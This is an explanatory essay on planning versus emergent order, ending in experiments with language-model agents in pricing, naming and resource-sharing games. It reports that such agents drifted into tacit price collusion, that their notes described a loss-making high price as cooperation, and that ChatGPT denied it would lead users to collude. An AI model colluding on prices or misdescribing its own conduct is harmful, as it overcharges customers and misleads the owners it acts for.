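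In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott describes how three American experts planned a 375,000-acre Soviet wheat farm in southern Russia from a hotel room in Chicago. They had large flat fields, new tractors and the example of big American farms. The farm failed as a business, and Scott thinks the reasons were mostly local, such as its soil, weather, roads and workers. He uses the Greek word *metis* for the practical knowledge the planners lacked, which people gain by working in one place for a long time. This is close to Hayek's knowledge problem, although Scott stresses that large capitalist firms can ignore local knowledge too.

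From 1929, Stalin's government forced most of the Soviet Union's roughly 25 million peasant households onto collective farms. Many peasants killed and ate their animals rather than hand them over, and within about five years the country had lost nearly half its cattle and horses. At least five million people died of famine in 1932 and 1933.

Scott argues that collectivisation nevertheless achieved one of its aims. Officials had struggled to find out how much grain each household grew, let alone take it. A collective farm had one set of accounts and one manager, and it had to deliver the state's share first. Between 1928 and 1931 the state roughly doubled the grain it collected, although the harvest did not grow. The government therefore gained much more control over who got the grain than over how much was grown.

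Scott thinks the worst disasters of state planning need four things at once: a government that simplifies society in order to manage it, excessive faith in scientific design, the power to impose that design by force, and a population too weak to resist. He doesn't conclude that states should never plan.

### "It will backfire"

Stories like this can lead people to dismiss any ambitious plan, a habit the economist Albert Hirschman criticised in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). He found that opponents of the French Revolution, of votes for everyone and of the welfare state kept using the same three arguments. They said that the reform would have the opposite of its intended effect (perversity), change nothing (futility), or endanger something valuable that people already had (jeopardy).

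The English Poor Laws are one of his cases. Critics in the 1830s claimed that relief for the poor was creating the poverty it was meant to cure, and this argument helped bring about the harsh law of 1834. The economic historian Mark Blaug re-examined the evidence in 1963 and concluded that relief had mostly been a response to low wages and seasonal unemployment, not their cause.

Hirschman accepted that some reforms backfire, but he argued that people claim this far more often than it happens, because the argument sounds clever and lets them oppose a reform without opposing its aim. An unwelcome side effect usually cancels only part of the benefit. Drivers who wear seat belts may drive a little less carefully, but they would have to become much more careless to cause as many deaths as the belts prevent. Many side effects are good. Compulsory schooling was meant to educate children, but it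 also made it easier for their mothers to take jobs.

He also noticed that the arguments from perversity and futility conflict. If a reform can make things much worse, society responds strongly to what governments do, and another reform might make things much better. He thought reformers had bad habits of their own, such as claiming that history was on their side.

Neither his criticism nor Merton's five reasons show how often plans work. Scott's evidence can't show it either, because he set out to explain failures. To find out, one would at least also have to look at plans that succeeded.

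### Two plans that worked

In 1967, when smallpox still infected more than ten million people a year, the World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign to eradicate it. The last person to catch it naturally, a hospital cook in Somalia, fell ill in October 1977. The only known cases since then came from a laboratory accident in England in 1978.

The original plan for eradicating smallpox was to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of the population in every affected country. But in eastern Nigeria in late 1966, the American doctor William Foege didn't have enough vaccine, so his team looked for cases and vaccinated the people around them. The outbreak stopped even though fewer than half the people in the region had been vaccinated. The campaign then adopted this method elsewhere. It succeeded partly because its leaders were willing to change the plan.

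The WHO had also tried to eradicate malaria, starting in 1955, but gave up that goal in 1969. The same organisation ran two similar campaigns at about the same time, with opposite results. Smallpox was easier to eradicate because it infected only humans, gave nearly everyone who caught it a visible rash, and could be prevented for years with one cheap dose of vaccine. People can carry malaria without feeling ill, and the mosquitoes that spread it evolved resistance to DDT, the main insecticide.

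The Montreal Protocol is a treaty to protect the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed in 1987 to halve their production of CFCs, and as evidence of the damage grew and substitutes improved, they later agreed to a complete ban. Every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty, and production of the chemicals it covers has fallen by about 99 per cent.

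The Montreal Protocol overcame the competitive pressure that has defeated many technology bans. It barred its members from trading CFCs with countries that stayed out, which made staying out expensive. Richer countries also paid poorer ones to switch from CFCs. Only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the replacements.

The treaty to phase out CFCs also had side effects. Many of the replacements, called HFCs, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those too. But CFCs warm the planet even more, so the treaty has slowed climate change considerably, though that was not its original purpose.

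Both cases come close to passing the test for control. If governments had wanted to leave smallpox alone, it would almost certainly still be killing people. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA simulated a world that kept producing more CFCs every year, and found it would have lost about two thirds of its ozone by 2065.

Both campaigns had a single measurable target, either cases of a disease or tonnes of a gas, and got quick and fairly honest information about whether they were working. Both also had a cheap alternative to what they were trying to end, and hardly anyone stood to lose much. Two successes can't prove that these features were the reason, but the failures also suggest that they mattered. The malaria campaign had a clear target but lost its cheap method of control. Governments can measure carbon dioxide emissions quite well and have promised to cut them since the 1990s,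 but substitutes for coal and oil were expensive until recently, and global emissions have risen by more than half since 1990.

### How far and for how long

There is therefore good evidence of control worldwide, but only over narrow outcomes and for periods of up to about forty years. The two successes are likely to last for different reasons. Smallpox has no animal host, so it will stay away without further effort unless someone releases it. The ozone layer needs continued attention. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell sharply after the Chinese authorities took action. Without those measurements, the factories could have gone on making the gas.

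The studies of leaders show that they influence broad outcomes, such as how rich a country becomes or how it is governed, over five to ten years, but the studies can't measure effects much beyond that. Holding power for longer doesn't necessarily help leaders achieve what they want. The Soviet government controlled its farms for about sixty years and wanted plentiful grain the whole time, but from the 1970s it had to buy large amounts from the United States.

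## Does an undesigned order work better when its members are more intelligent?

An undesigned order might work better with more intelligent members even if none of them controls it. One way to test this is to remove the intelligence and see what gets worse. In 1993 the economists Dan Gode and Shyam Sunder did this by running a market in which computer programs chose their prices at random.

### Traders who bid at random

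The market had six buyers and six sellers. Each buyer knew privately what a unit was worth to him, and each seller knew what it would cost her. A buyer who pays $80 for a unit worth $100 to him gains $20. Traders could call out bids and offers at any moment, and a trade took place whenever a bid met an offer. Economists call this a continuous double auction. Gode and Sunder measured its efficiency as the traders' total gains divided by the largest total possible.

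They ran the market first with business students and then with computer programs they called "zero-intelligence" traders. Sunder (2023) recalls in *The importance of structural rationality* that each program ran on a single line of code. A buyer program bid a random amount between zero and the unit's value to it, and a seller program asked for a random amount between its cost and $200. The programs had no memory, didn't learn and weren't designed to maximise their profits.

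*Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) reports that the students and the random programs both reached an efficiency of about 99 per cent across five patterns of supply and demand. Gode and Sunder suspected a bug and spent months looking for it. They found and fixed many, but the result didn't change.

Programs that could also trade at a loss did worse, with an efficiency of about 90 per cent and prices that never settled. Sunder thinks a ban on losses is such a weak form of rationality that it hardly differs from a market's own requirement that traders pay their bills. This slightly understates the rationality a real buyer needs, because she first has to work out what something is worth to her, and the traders in the experiment already had that information.

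### How an auction makes up for its traders

A simple case shows why random bids can work so well. Suppose a seller has a painting she doesn't want. Alice values it at £100, and hundreds of other people value it at £50. Everyone bids a random amount up to their own value, and the highest bidder gets the painting.

With so many rivals, their highest bid will be very close to £50. Alice is equally likely to bid any amount up to £100, so she loses half the time. Each loss wastes £50, so the average waste is £25. If the rivals valued the painting at £90, Alice would lose nine times out of ten, but each loss would waste only £10. If they valued it at £10, each loss would waste £90, but she would lose only one time in ten. The average waste is £9 in both cases. Rivals who want the painting least are also the least likely to get it, so average efficiency never falls below 75 per cent, the same lower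 bound that Sunder reports. If the painting instead went to a person chosen at random, and the rivals hardly wanted it, efficiency would be close to zero.

The lower bound rises to 81 per cent if sellers can also make offers, because a rival then has to outbid Alice and meet the seller's price. Repeated bidding matters even more, because in an auction that ends after one round, random traders often fail to agree on any price, and the bound is only 50 per cent.

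These results depend a good deal on the details of the auction. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* repeated Gode and Sunder's experiment and found that the outcome relied on a subtle assumption about the auction's procedure, which earlier researchers had overlooked. Generalising from one kind of auction to markets as a whole is therefore risky, but the finding supports Sunder's view that the rules largely determine the outcome.

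### What random traders get wrong

An efficient market can still have the wrong prices. Cliff and Bruten showed in *Zero is Not Enough* that when supply and demand are asymmetric, random traders' average price can be far from the price economic theory predicts.

Say ten sellers each have one unit that cost £50, and five buyers each want one unit, which they value at £100. Only five sellers can find a buyer, so the sellers should undercut one another until the price is close to £50. Random sellers don't undercut one another, so they trade at prices anywhere between £50 and £100, and on average well above £50. Efficiency is still 100 per cent once all five buyers have a unit, but the sellers keep much of the gain that competition should have given to the buyers. Cliff and Bruten found that slightly more intelligent traders, which adjust their prices in response to the market, behave more like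 people.

Intelligence can therefore make an individual trader richer even when it adds almost nothing to the traders' total gains. In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman put a program that learns by trial and error into a simulated market of zero-intelligence traders, and the program found ways to profit at their expense. If everyone then buys a better program to keep up, they may all spend money without making the market much more efficient.

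Intelligence also doesn't protect a market from bubbles. Ladley describes experiments in which people trade an asset that pays a dividend in each of a fixed number of periods, so its value falls as fewer payments remain. Human traders still often push the price well above that value before it crashes. They can buy in order to resell, so they have to guess what others will pay.

### A bar that is fun until it fills up

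The economist Brian Arthur devised a problem that consists entirely of such guesses. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994), 100 people decide separately each Thursday whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Those who go enjoy the evening if fewer than 60 people turn up, and otherwise wish they had stayed at home. Each person knows only how many people came in earlier weeks.

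Suppose attendance over the last five weeks was 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35, and people forecast this week's attendance in four ways:

| Forecasting rule | Forecast | People using it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as last week | 35 | 45 | Go |
| The same as two weeks ago | 22 | 25 | Go |
| The same as five weeks ago | 76 | 20 | Stay at home |
| As far above 50 as last week was below it | 65 | 10 | Stay at home |

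Seventy people go, and the bar is too crowded. Those who stayed at home made better forecasts, so others may want to copy them. But no forecasting rule can be right for everybody, because if everyone adopts the same one, they will all go or all stay at home, and the forecast will be wrong either way.

Arthur simulated this by giving each person a random handful of forecasting rules, drawn from several dozen kinds. Each person followed whichever of their rules had been most accurate so far. Average attendance settled at 60, although people kept changing which rules they followed. He suspected that cleverer forecasters would make little difference.

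However, to judge how well people coordinate, one has to look at how much attendance varies from week to week, not only at the average. If 20 people come one week and 100 the next, the average is still 60, but the bar is nearly empty on one night and unbearably crowded on the other.

### More memory, up to a point

In 1997 the physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang simplified Arthur's problem into the minority game. An odd number of players each choose side 0 or side 1, and those on the less popular side win. A player with a memory of three sees which side won each of the last three rounds. Eight patterns are possible, and a strategy is a fixed choice of side for each one. Every player gets two strategies at random and uses the one that would have won more often so far.

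In *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, Savit, Manuca and Riolo ran the game with 101 players and varied their memory. If the players had all tossed coins, the number on each side would typically have differed from half by about five. Players with short memories produced much larger swings. The swings shrank as memory grew and were smallest at a memory of six, where they were below the coin-tossing level. With longer memories, they slowly grew back towards that level.

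Players with short memories do badly because they learn the same lesson at the same time. The table follows what happens each time a particular pattern, such as 0-1-1, comes up:

| Occurrence of the pattern | Players choosing side 1 | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| First | 48 | 48, on side 1 |
| Second | About 76 | About 25, on side 0 |
| Third | About half | Slightly under half |

After the first round, every strategy that recommended side 1 for this pattern gains a point. About three quarters of the players hold at least one such strategy, so they tend to choose side 1 together when the pattern returns, and they lose. The strategies that recommended side 0 then gain a point, which levels the scores, and the cycle restarts.

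A longer memory seems to help because it gives players more ways to differ, so fewer of them make the same choice at once, rather than because it shows them real patterns in the game's history. Yeung and Zhang (2008), in *Minority Games*, report that the physicist Andrea Cavagna replaced the history with a random string that all the players saw, and the swings hardly changed. When the string is very long, the players' choices are almost unrelated, as if they were tossing coins. *Trader dynamics in a model market* also points to variety as the cause, since it found that a population with two different memory lengths can win more on average than one with a single length.

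### Seven language models and a shared resource

The players in these games are very simple programs. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, the physicist Neil Johnson (2026) set up a similar game for seven small language models, with 124 million to 410 million parameters each. In each round, every model either requested a shared resource, such as a charging point for an electric car, or held back. The resource had a capacity of one to six models, and it overloaded if requests exceeded its capacity.

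Each model saw a list of how many agents had made requests in recent rounds and predicted the next number. Johnson's software turned the prediction into a probability that there would be room. "Followers" tended to request the resource when their model expected room, and "anti-followers" tended to do the opposite. Johnson compared five populations:

1. Identical agents that requested the resource at random, with a fixed probability.
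2. Identical agents that learned from their wins and losses how far to follow the forecast.
3. Different models that always followed their own forecasts.
4. Different models that also learned.
5. Different models that learned and also formed groups with similar agents.

He ran each of the last three populations 20 times at every capacity, with 500 rounds per run. When capacity was less than about half the number of agents, the random agents caused the fewest overloads and the identical learners caused the most. When capacity was well above half, the two most sophisticated populations hardly ever overloaded the resource. The crossover was also near half with 11 and 15 agents.

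Johnson attributes the effect of groups to their size. Seven agents usually split into two opposing groups of three and one loner. Three agents acting together overload a capacity of two, but they do less damage than seven acting together. In runs with 15 agents, forming groups reduced overloads by 11.9 percentage points at a capacity of six and increased them by 8.9 points at a capacity of ten.

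He advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations to give the cars identical cheap software, and a city with five stations to invest in varied models that learn. But his evidence is weaker than this advice suggests, because he matched the random agents' request rate to the capacity. With two places for seven agents, each random agent made a request with a probability of two sevenths. The other agents knew neither the capacity nor how many rivals they had.

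It is easy to calculate how much this matters. The table compares agents that have the right rate with agents that simply toss a fair coin whatever the capacity:

| Capacity for seven agents | Overloads at the right rate | Overloads with a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

Coin-tossers have no intelligence, yet they do worse than the well-tuned agents when the resource is scarce and better when it is plentiful, with a crossover at half. Johnson's more sophisticated agents seem to have behaved rather like coin-tossers. He reports that about three or four of the seven made requests even when there was room for more. This may be partly because he started them at evenly spaced points between complete follower and complete anti-follower, so their tendencies roughly cancelled out. Much of the crossover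 may therefore come from how often the agents made requests rather than how intelligent they were.

Johnson also found that some agents did very well while the system failed. At a capacity of one, followers in the population that formed groups won 84.2 per cent of rounds, though the resource overloaded in 91.5 per cent of them. An agent wins either by using the resource when it doesn't overload or by holding back when it does. Only 8.5 per cent of rounds had no overload, so at least nine tenths of the followers' wins came from holding back, which a driver who needed to charge a car would hardly count as winning.

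The scoring even rewards overloads, so agents that learn from it aren't learning to keep the system running. If one of the seven agents takes the only place, it wins and the other six lose, but if two try and both fail, the other five win.

### Are larger models worse?

Johnson cites an earlier study, *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), as evidence that his result doesn't depend on using small models. In that study, groups of three or four commercial models played a version of the El Farol game. Unlike Johnson's small models, they were told both the capacity and the number of players.

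With four agents and two places, small models such as GPT-3.5 overloaded the system in 53.8 per cent of rounds, and larger ones such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 72.5 per cent. Agents that tossed fair coins would have overloaded it in 31.25 per cent.

The comparison between large and small models is less reliable than the one with coins. Mori and Johnson also gave the agents personalities and varied several other things between runs, which they acknowledge may have affected the result. In groups of three large models with one place, agents told to be cautious overloaded the system in 25 per cent of rounds, about as often as well-tuned random agents would, while agents told to be optimistic did so in 89 per cent. A slightly different mix of personalities could therefore account for the 19-point gap between large and small models. More capable models have also come out since.

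Mori and Johnson suggest that large models fail because they reason alike. If *N* agents each make a request with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two agents' choices is *ρ*, the variance of total demand is

*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*].

A correlation of 0.1 raises the variance by 30 per cent for four agents, but makes it about a hundred times larger for a thousand. This could matter a lot if millions of people rely on the same few models. But correlation doesn't explain the study's own results very well, because when all the agents in a group had the same personality, their choices were nearly uncorrelated from round to round. The optimists overloaded the system because each made a request about nine times out of ten.

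None of these agents could talk to one another, but *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) let 20 language-model agents do so. As Mori and Johnson describe it, the agents formed social groups, and attendance settled slightly above the bar's limit, so they came fairly close to solving the problem.

### Putting the clues together

Intelligence might be more useful when a group has to find an answer that stays the same whatever its members do. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) tested this with a puzzle that had twelve possible answers and sixteen clue cards. A card might rule out answers K and E. No agent saw enough cards to solve the puzzle alone.

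Han compared two ways of improving the group. One was to use a larger model, with 70 billion parameters instead of 8 billion. The other was to keep the small model and add an institution, meaning a set of rules for how the agents share information and decide:

1. Four agents each receive four different cards, so that together they see all sixteen.
2. Each agent copies its clues into a standard form.
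3. Software checks every entry against the card the agent saw.
4. The correct entries go into a shared table, and a final agent uses it to choose an answer.

The small models with these rules solved 58 more puzzles in every hundred than the large ones without them, using the same cards and the same number of calls to the model. Accuracy depended heavily on how much of the pack the agents saw between them. When three agents saw only two cards each, the small models' accuracy was 0.26. It rose to 0.96 when the three agents saw four cards each, even though they still missed part of the pack, and reached 1.00 when four agents covered all sixteen cards.

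This is closely related to Hayek's knowledge problem, because the group had all the facts it needed but no single member had all of them. A better reasoner can infer more from the clues it has, but it can't work out what is written on a card it has never seen.

Rules also helped when some reports were false. In another puzzle, several agents repeated the same wrong clue, and voting or debate only made the group more confident in it. Small models that checked each claim against the original record beat the large model by 0.68. In a related test, software that checked only a report's format let a false report through, and accuracy was 0.50 lower than when the software compared the report with the record.

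The advantage of good rules disappeared in three situations:

- **Nobody could check the reports.** In a simulation where some agents gained by lying, auditing a tenth of the reports roughly doubled accuracy, from 0.265 to 0.535. When an audit couldn't reveal whether a report was false, even the harshest penalties achieved nothing.
- **A better model could do the work itself.** Han tested three stronger models on tasks such as keeping track of outdated records and deciding which expert to trust. The rules added nothing for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could already do this unaided. They helped Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat and DeepSeek V3.2 a great deal. In a separate test, a trained search program also found relevant evidence better than Han's hand-written method did.
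- **The final agent couldn't use the result.** Given exactly the same evidence, models answered less accurately when it came as a structured summary than when they simply got the passages in order.

These were mostly artificial puzzles, and the software could always consult the original card, a record that real organisations often lack. The second situation also suggests that some rules are worth having only until better models arrive. But Han didn't test the strongest models on the scattered clues, and those models would still need a way to gather enough of the cards in one place.

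### When outguessing others is the whole game

The answer to the clue puzzle is still F when every agent has worked it out, but a prediction that the bar will be quiet tonight is right only if few others make it. This is why the two reward intelligence differently. Someone who gets better at forecasting bar attendance gains an advantage over the others, but loses it when they improve too. As with the drivers in Braess's paradox, people can all reason correctly and still end up worse off.

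Added intelligence is therefore most likely to improve an undesigned order when the useful facts are scattered among its members and someone can check them. It should also do little harm when resources are ample, since no one needs to forecast attendance at a bar that can seat everyone. It helps least when there isn't enough for everyone and each member gains by outguessing the rest. Most of the evidence comes from small, artificial games, but the reasoning doesn't depend on which AI model is used.

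Many real markets contain both kinds of problem. A trader who discovers that a mine has flooded adds new information to the price of tin, while one who guesses that her rivals are about to sell and sells a second before them mainly takes money from them. More intelligent traders will probably do more of both.

Scarcity is also much easier to handle under different rules. Seven cars sharing two chargers need only a rota in which each car charges in two rounds out of every seven. The chargers would always be full and never overload, and no car would need to forecast anything. Most of these experiments fixed the rules in advance and gave the agents no way to agree on such a rota, so they can't show whether more intelligent agents would be better at inventing one. Agents would also have to keep to the rota, and a car with an empty battery gains by charging out of turn.

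## What do groups of AI agents do that nobody told them to do?

Seven cars could share two chargers by following a rota, but first they would have to settle on the same rota. Groups of language models can settle on a shared rule without a leader, at least when the rule is as simple as what to call something.

### Agreeing on a name

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested this with the naming game, which researchers had already tried on people. At each step, two agents drawn at random from a group of 24 each choose one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees only its own last five turns. Its instructions are to maximise its own points, and they don't mention a group.

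At first most pairs fail. But an agent that succeeds with a letter nearly always uses it again, so a letter that is slightly more common by chance succeeds more often and spreads. Soon the whole group uses one letter. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

This doesn't take much intelligence. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes a version for very simple programs. One program sends another a word it has stored, or a new one. If the other program already has that word, both delete all their other words. If not, it adds the word to its store. These programs also end up with a single word, but in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) they needed a median of 2,076 pairings. The language models that reached agreement did so between two and 28 times faster, the fastest in about six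 turns per agent.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) objects that the game rewards agents for matching, and that researchers already knew such rewards produce conventions. The objection is fair, but neither the researchers who designed the game nor any agent chose which letter the agents would agree on.

Ten equally good letters should each win about a tenth of the time, but some won far more often, even in models that showed no preference on their first turn. Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in a game with only two letters, Q and M. With no history, Meta's Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from a coin toss. After two failures, however, an agent that had tried Q and then M stuck with M 55 per cent of the time, while one that had tried M and then Q stuck with Q only 15 per cent of the time. M was ahead by the third turn, and copying then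 spread it through the group.

Ashery and colleagues conclude that groups can be biased when their members are not, but the members are unbiased only when they have no history. The researchers found the cause by giving single agents different histories, so a thorough enough test of one agent can reveal the bias, although just asking it to pick a letter can't.

This bias matters more in larger groups. *In Search of Machine Normativity* describes a follow-up in which Flint and colleagues simulated large populations using probabilities taken from real models. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. Chance largely cancels out in a big group, leaving the bias that all the members share. In the Music Lab experiment, different songs became hits in different worlds, but large groups of identical agents might produce the same hit every time.

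In laboratory experiments with people, it takes a determined minority of about a quarter of the group to overturn a convention. When Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other letter, the share needed ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. One model's groups abandoned the less favoured letter without any pressure. The later benchmark produced estimated tipping points for seven of its twelve models. Two tipped at 20 per cent and five needed at least 30, so none fell within the human range of 21 to 25. Groups of language models also have tipping points, but these are a poor guide to how many people it would take to change a human custom.

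### High prices without an agreement

It doesn't matter much which letter a group chooses, but a convention among sellers can cost their customers money. Most experiments on this use a market with two sellers of similar products. Suppose each unit costs $1 to make. If each seller sets the most profitable price given the other's price, both charge about $1.47 and each earns $22 a round. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge $1.92 and earn $34 a round from each.

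Each seller is tempted to undercut the monopoly price. Whether this pays depends on what the rival does next:

| What happens | First round | Second round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sellers stay at $1.92 | $34 | $34 | $68 |
| You cut to $1.66 and your rival does nothing | $41 | $41 | $82 |
| You cut to $1.66, then both charge $1.47 | $41 | $22 | $63 |

A single round of retaliation is enough to turn the gain into a loss. If the rival returns to $1.92 once you do, you also gain by ending the price war. Each seller only has to respond to the other's last price and expect the other to do the same, so they never have to talk to each other.

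Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that simple programs can learn to charge more than the competitive price. The programs used Q-learning, in which each kept a table of how profitable each price had been in each situation. They tried prices at random at first and gradually settled on the best. If one program undercut the other, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and then both prices gradually rose again.

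The learning took about a million rounds. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) compares this with a real market where prices change about once an hour. At that rate, a million rounds would take 114 years.

Language models don't need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. They told each agent to maximise its long-run profit and said nothing about cooperating or retaliating. Prices rose above the competitive level of $1.47. Small changes in the instructions had large effects. Agents told to avoid anything that would undermine profitability earned close to monopoly profits, while those reminded that a lower price usually increases sales charged less, though still more than the competitive price. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the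 experiment with the first wording and GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and the average price was $1.79.

The agents wrote plans for themselves after each round and nearly always mentioned price wars as something to avoid. To see whether these plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to an earlier round of finished runs, replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let that agent set its price again. The price rose by about 4 cents on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about as much.

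The agents retaliated much less than these plans suggest. Even among the agents with the higher prices, when one seller's price was 10 cents lower, the other's next price was only about 1 cent lower. If a rival responded only that much, cutting from $1.92 to $1.66 would still raise a seller's profit. Larger cuts may have provoked a stronger response, but the expectation of a price war probably did more to keep prices up than price wars did.

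Something similar may be true of the older programs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs and confirmed that a single-round price cut usually didn't pay. But the programs responded to a price *rise* with the same burst of low prices, even though raising prices is a cooperative move. A seller could also have earned 17.5 per cent more on average by planning its whole sequence of prices around its rival's habits, and high prices lasted because neither program tried this.

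Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then switched off learning and paired each program with a stranger from another run. The original pairs had kept prices about two thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. With strangers, prices fell to 13 per cent of the way. The researchers conclude that collusion here is "a convention the pair keeps", rather than a strategy that either program has. On this view, the high price resembles the shared letter in the naming game, although it also makes customers pay more.

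### When the stranger is a copy

Two copies of a language model may already behave alike before they interact, whereas two Q-learning programs have to learn their convention together. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four sellers in each market and used the cheapest models from four companies, with as little reasoning as possible. In all 220 cases for each model, Gemini sellers opened at exactly $3.00 and Claude sellers at exactly $2.50.

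The monopoly price in this market was about $2.05, so both opening prices were too high even for a cartel. Prices usually came down within 30 rounds. But in 4 of the 20 markets with only Gemini sellers, they stayed at $3.00 to the end, and each seller earned less than half what it would have made under ordinary competition. According to the market's demand formula, a seller that cut its price to $1.90 while the others stayed at $3.00 would have earned about 15 times as much. No seller did this, and in their notes the agents described the situation as a stable, cooperative equilibrium.

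Four different people might also have started too high, but it is more likely that one of them would have tried a lower price. Suppose each of 1,000 shops has a 1 per cent chance of badly mispricing a product on a given day. If the shops make their mistakes independently, about ten are wrong on a typical day and customers can go elsewhere. If they all use a model that makes the mistake under the same conditions, then on average one day in 100 they are all wrong together and customers have no alternative. The average number of mistakes is the same in both cases.

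People make shared mistakes too, as financial bubbles show. Copies of a model also don't always act alike. The GPT sellers in Lee's experiment opened at widely varying prices, and markets made up only of them never settled.

Mixing models isn't a reliable remedy either. On average, mixed markets captured 31 per cent of the extra profit available to a monopoly, compared with 40 per cent for markets with a single model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers captured 92 per cent, the most of any combination. Markets with one seller of each kind captured only 2 per cent. Lee expects the ranking of the models to change as companies release new ones.

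Agents can also reach a bad outcome quickly. Markets of Claude sellers settled on a price within 10 to 15 rounds. If prices changed hourly, that would take less than a day, so the convention could be in place before any manager looked at it.

### Running the same market again

Groups of AI agents are useful for research because experimenters can run them again with one thing changed, which historians can't do with the French Revolution. Experimenters can also test control directly by changing a participant's goal and seeing whether the outcome changes.

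In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tested ways a regulator could keep prices competitive. With no regulator, two DeepSeek sellers given profit-focused instructions set prices 57 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Warning them that someone was monitoring the market reduced this to 24 per cent. Deducting a penalty from their profits when prices stayed high reduced it to 8 per cent, although nobody told the agents about the penalty. Adding a third seller that chose random prices around $1.47 had the largest effect, pushing the other two below the competitive price for a three-seller market. The exact figures are uncertain because each version was run only seven times. Still, a regulator who could change the agents' profits seems to have had much more control over prices than one who could only warn them.

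The software around a model also affects whether agents keep prices high. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), agents that saw the full history of their rivals' prices and chose a new price every round could keep prices high. Agents that saw only a summary of their own profits, and occasionally chose a range of prices to draw from, moved towards competition when they faced each other. A shop owner might therefore unknowingly raise prices across a town by choosing one pricing product over another. Asking the model might not help, since Fish and colleagues got the answer "no" when they asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers.

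### Agents with owners

Researchers wrote every instruction in these experiments, but agents outside the laboratory usually act for someone. Anthropic's *Project Deal* was a market held in its San Francisco office in December 2025. Claude agents advertised, haggled and made deals for employees, who then exchanged the actual goods, including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. NDTV's *Anthropic Ran Strange AI Marketplace With Agents Buying And Selling* reports that 69 people took part with $100 each. Claude first interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell and how it should negotiate, and their answers became their agents' instructions.

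The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each. People decided what to trade, but no one set the resulting pattern of prices and partners. According to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic ran a pilot called Project Deal where AI agents represented employees* (2026), Anthropic ran four versions of the market with different models. People with more advanced models got better deals, and those who did worse didn't appear to notice. This may be the most important result, because people who can't tell that their agent is getting them worse deals have no reason to replace it. But the traders were colleagues at the company that made the agents, so the experiment can't show how well such agents would deal with strangers trying to cheat them.

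Agents are harder to separate from their owners on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 of its agents for a month. They posted more after one of their posts became popular, picked up the habits of particular communities, and objected when others didn't follow them. Hostile posts early in a discussion led to more hostile replies. In other ways the agents were less like people. They drifted further from the personalities in their profiles as they interacted more, and they usually dropped out of a quarrel instead of escalating it.

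Owners may have prompted some of this behaviour. A person who sees that her agent's post was popular may tell it to write more, which would look just like an agent responding to votes. Outsiders may have interfered too, since *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) cites a report that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. The agents are perhaps more likely to have dropped out of quarrels on their own, because owners who wanted attention would have encouraged them to keep arguing, but that is a guess. To find out, researchers would need records of what owners told their agents, or a similar network where the researchers wrote all the instructions.

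Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) also think public posts aren't enough to tell how independent Moltbook's agents are. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, they argue that a true society of agents needs four things: members with their own objectives, shared rules, autonomy, and a large population that interacts over time. By this standard, none exists yet. The naming game has too few agents, and they lack separate objectives. The pricing experiments have conflicting objectives but only a handful of sellers. Moltbook is large enough, but outsiders can't tell what its agents are pursuing or who decides what they do. Undesigned order doesn't require all four conditions, since two sellers can produce it, but no experiment has yet shown what happens when all four are present.

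### From two sellers to an economy

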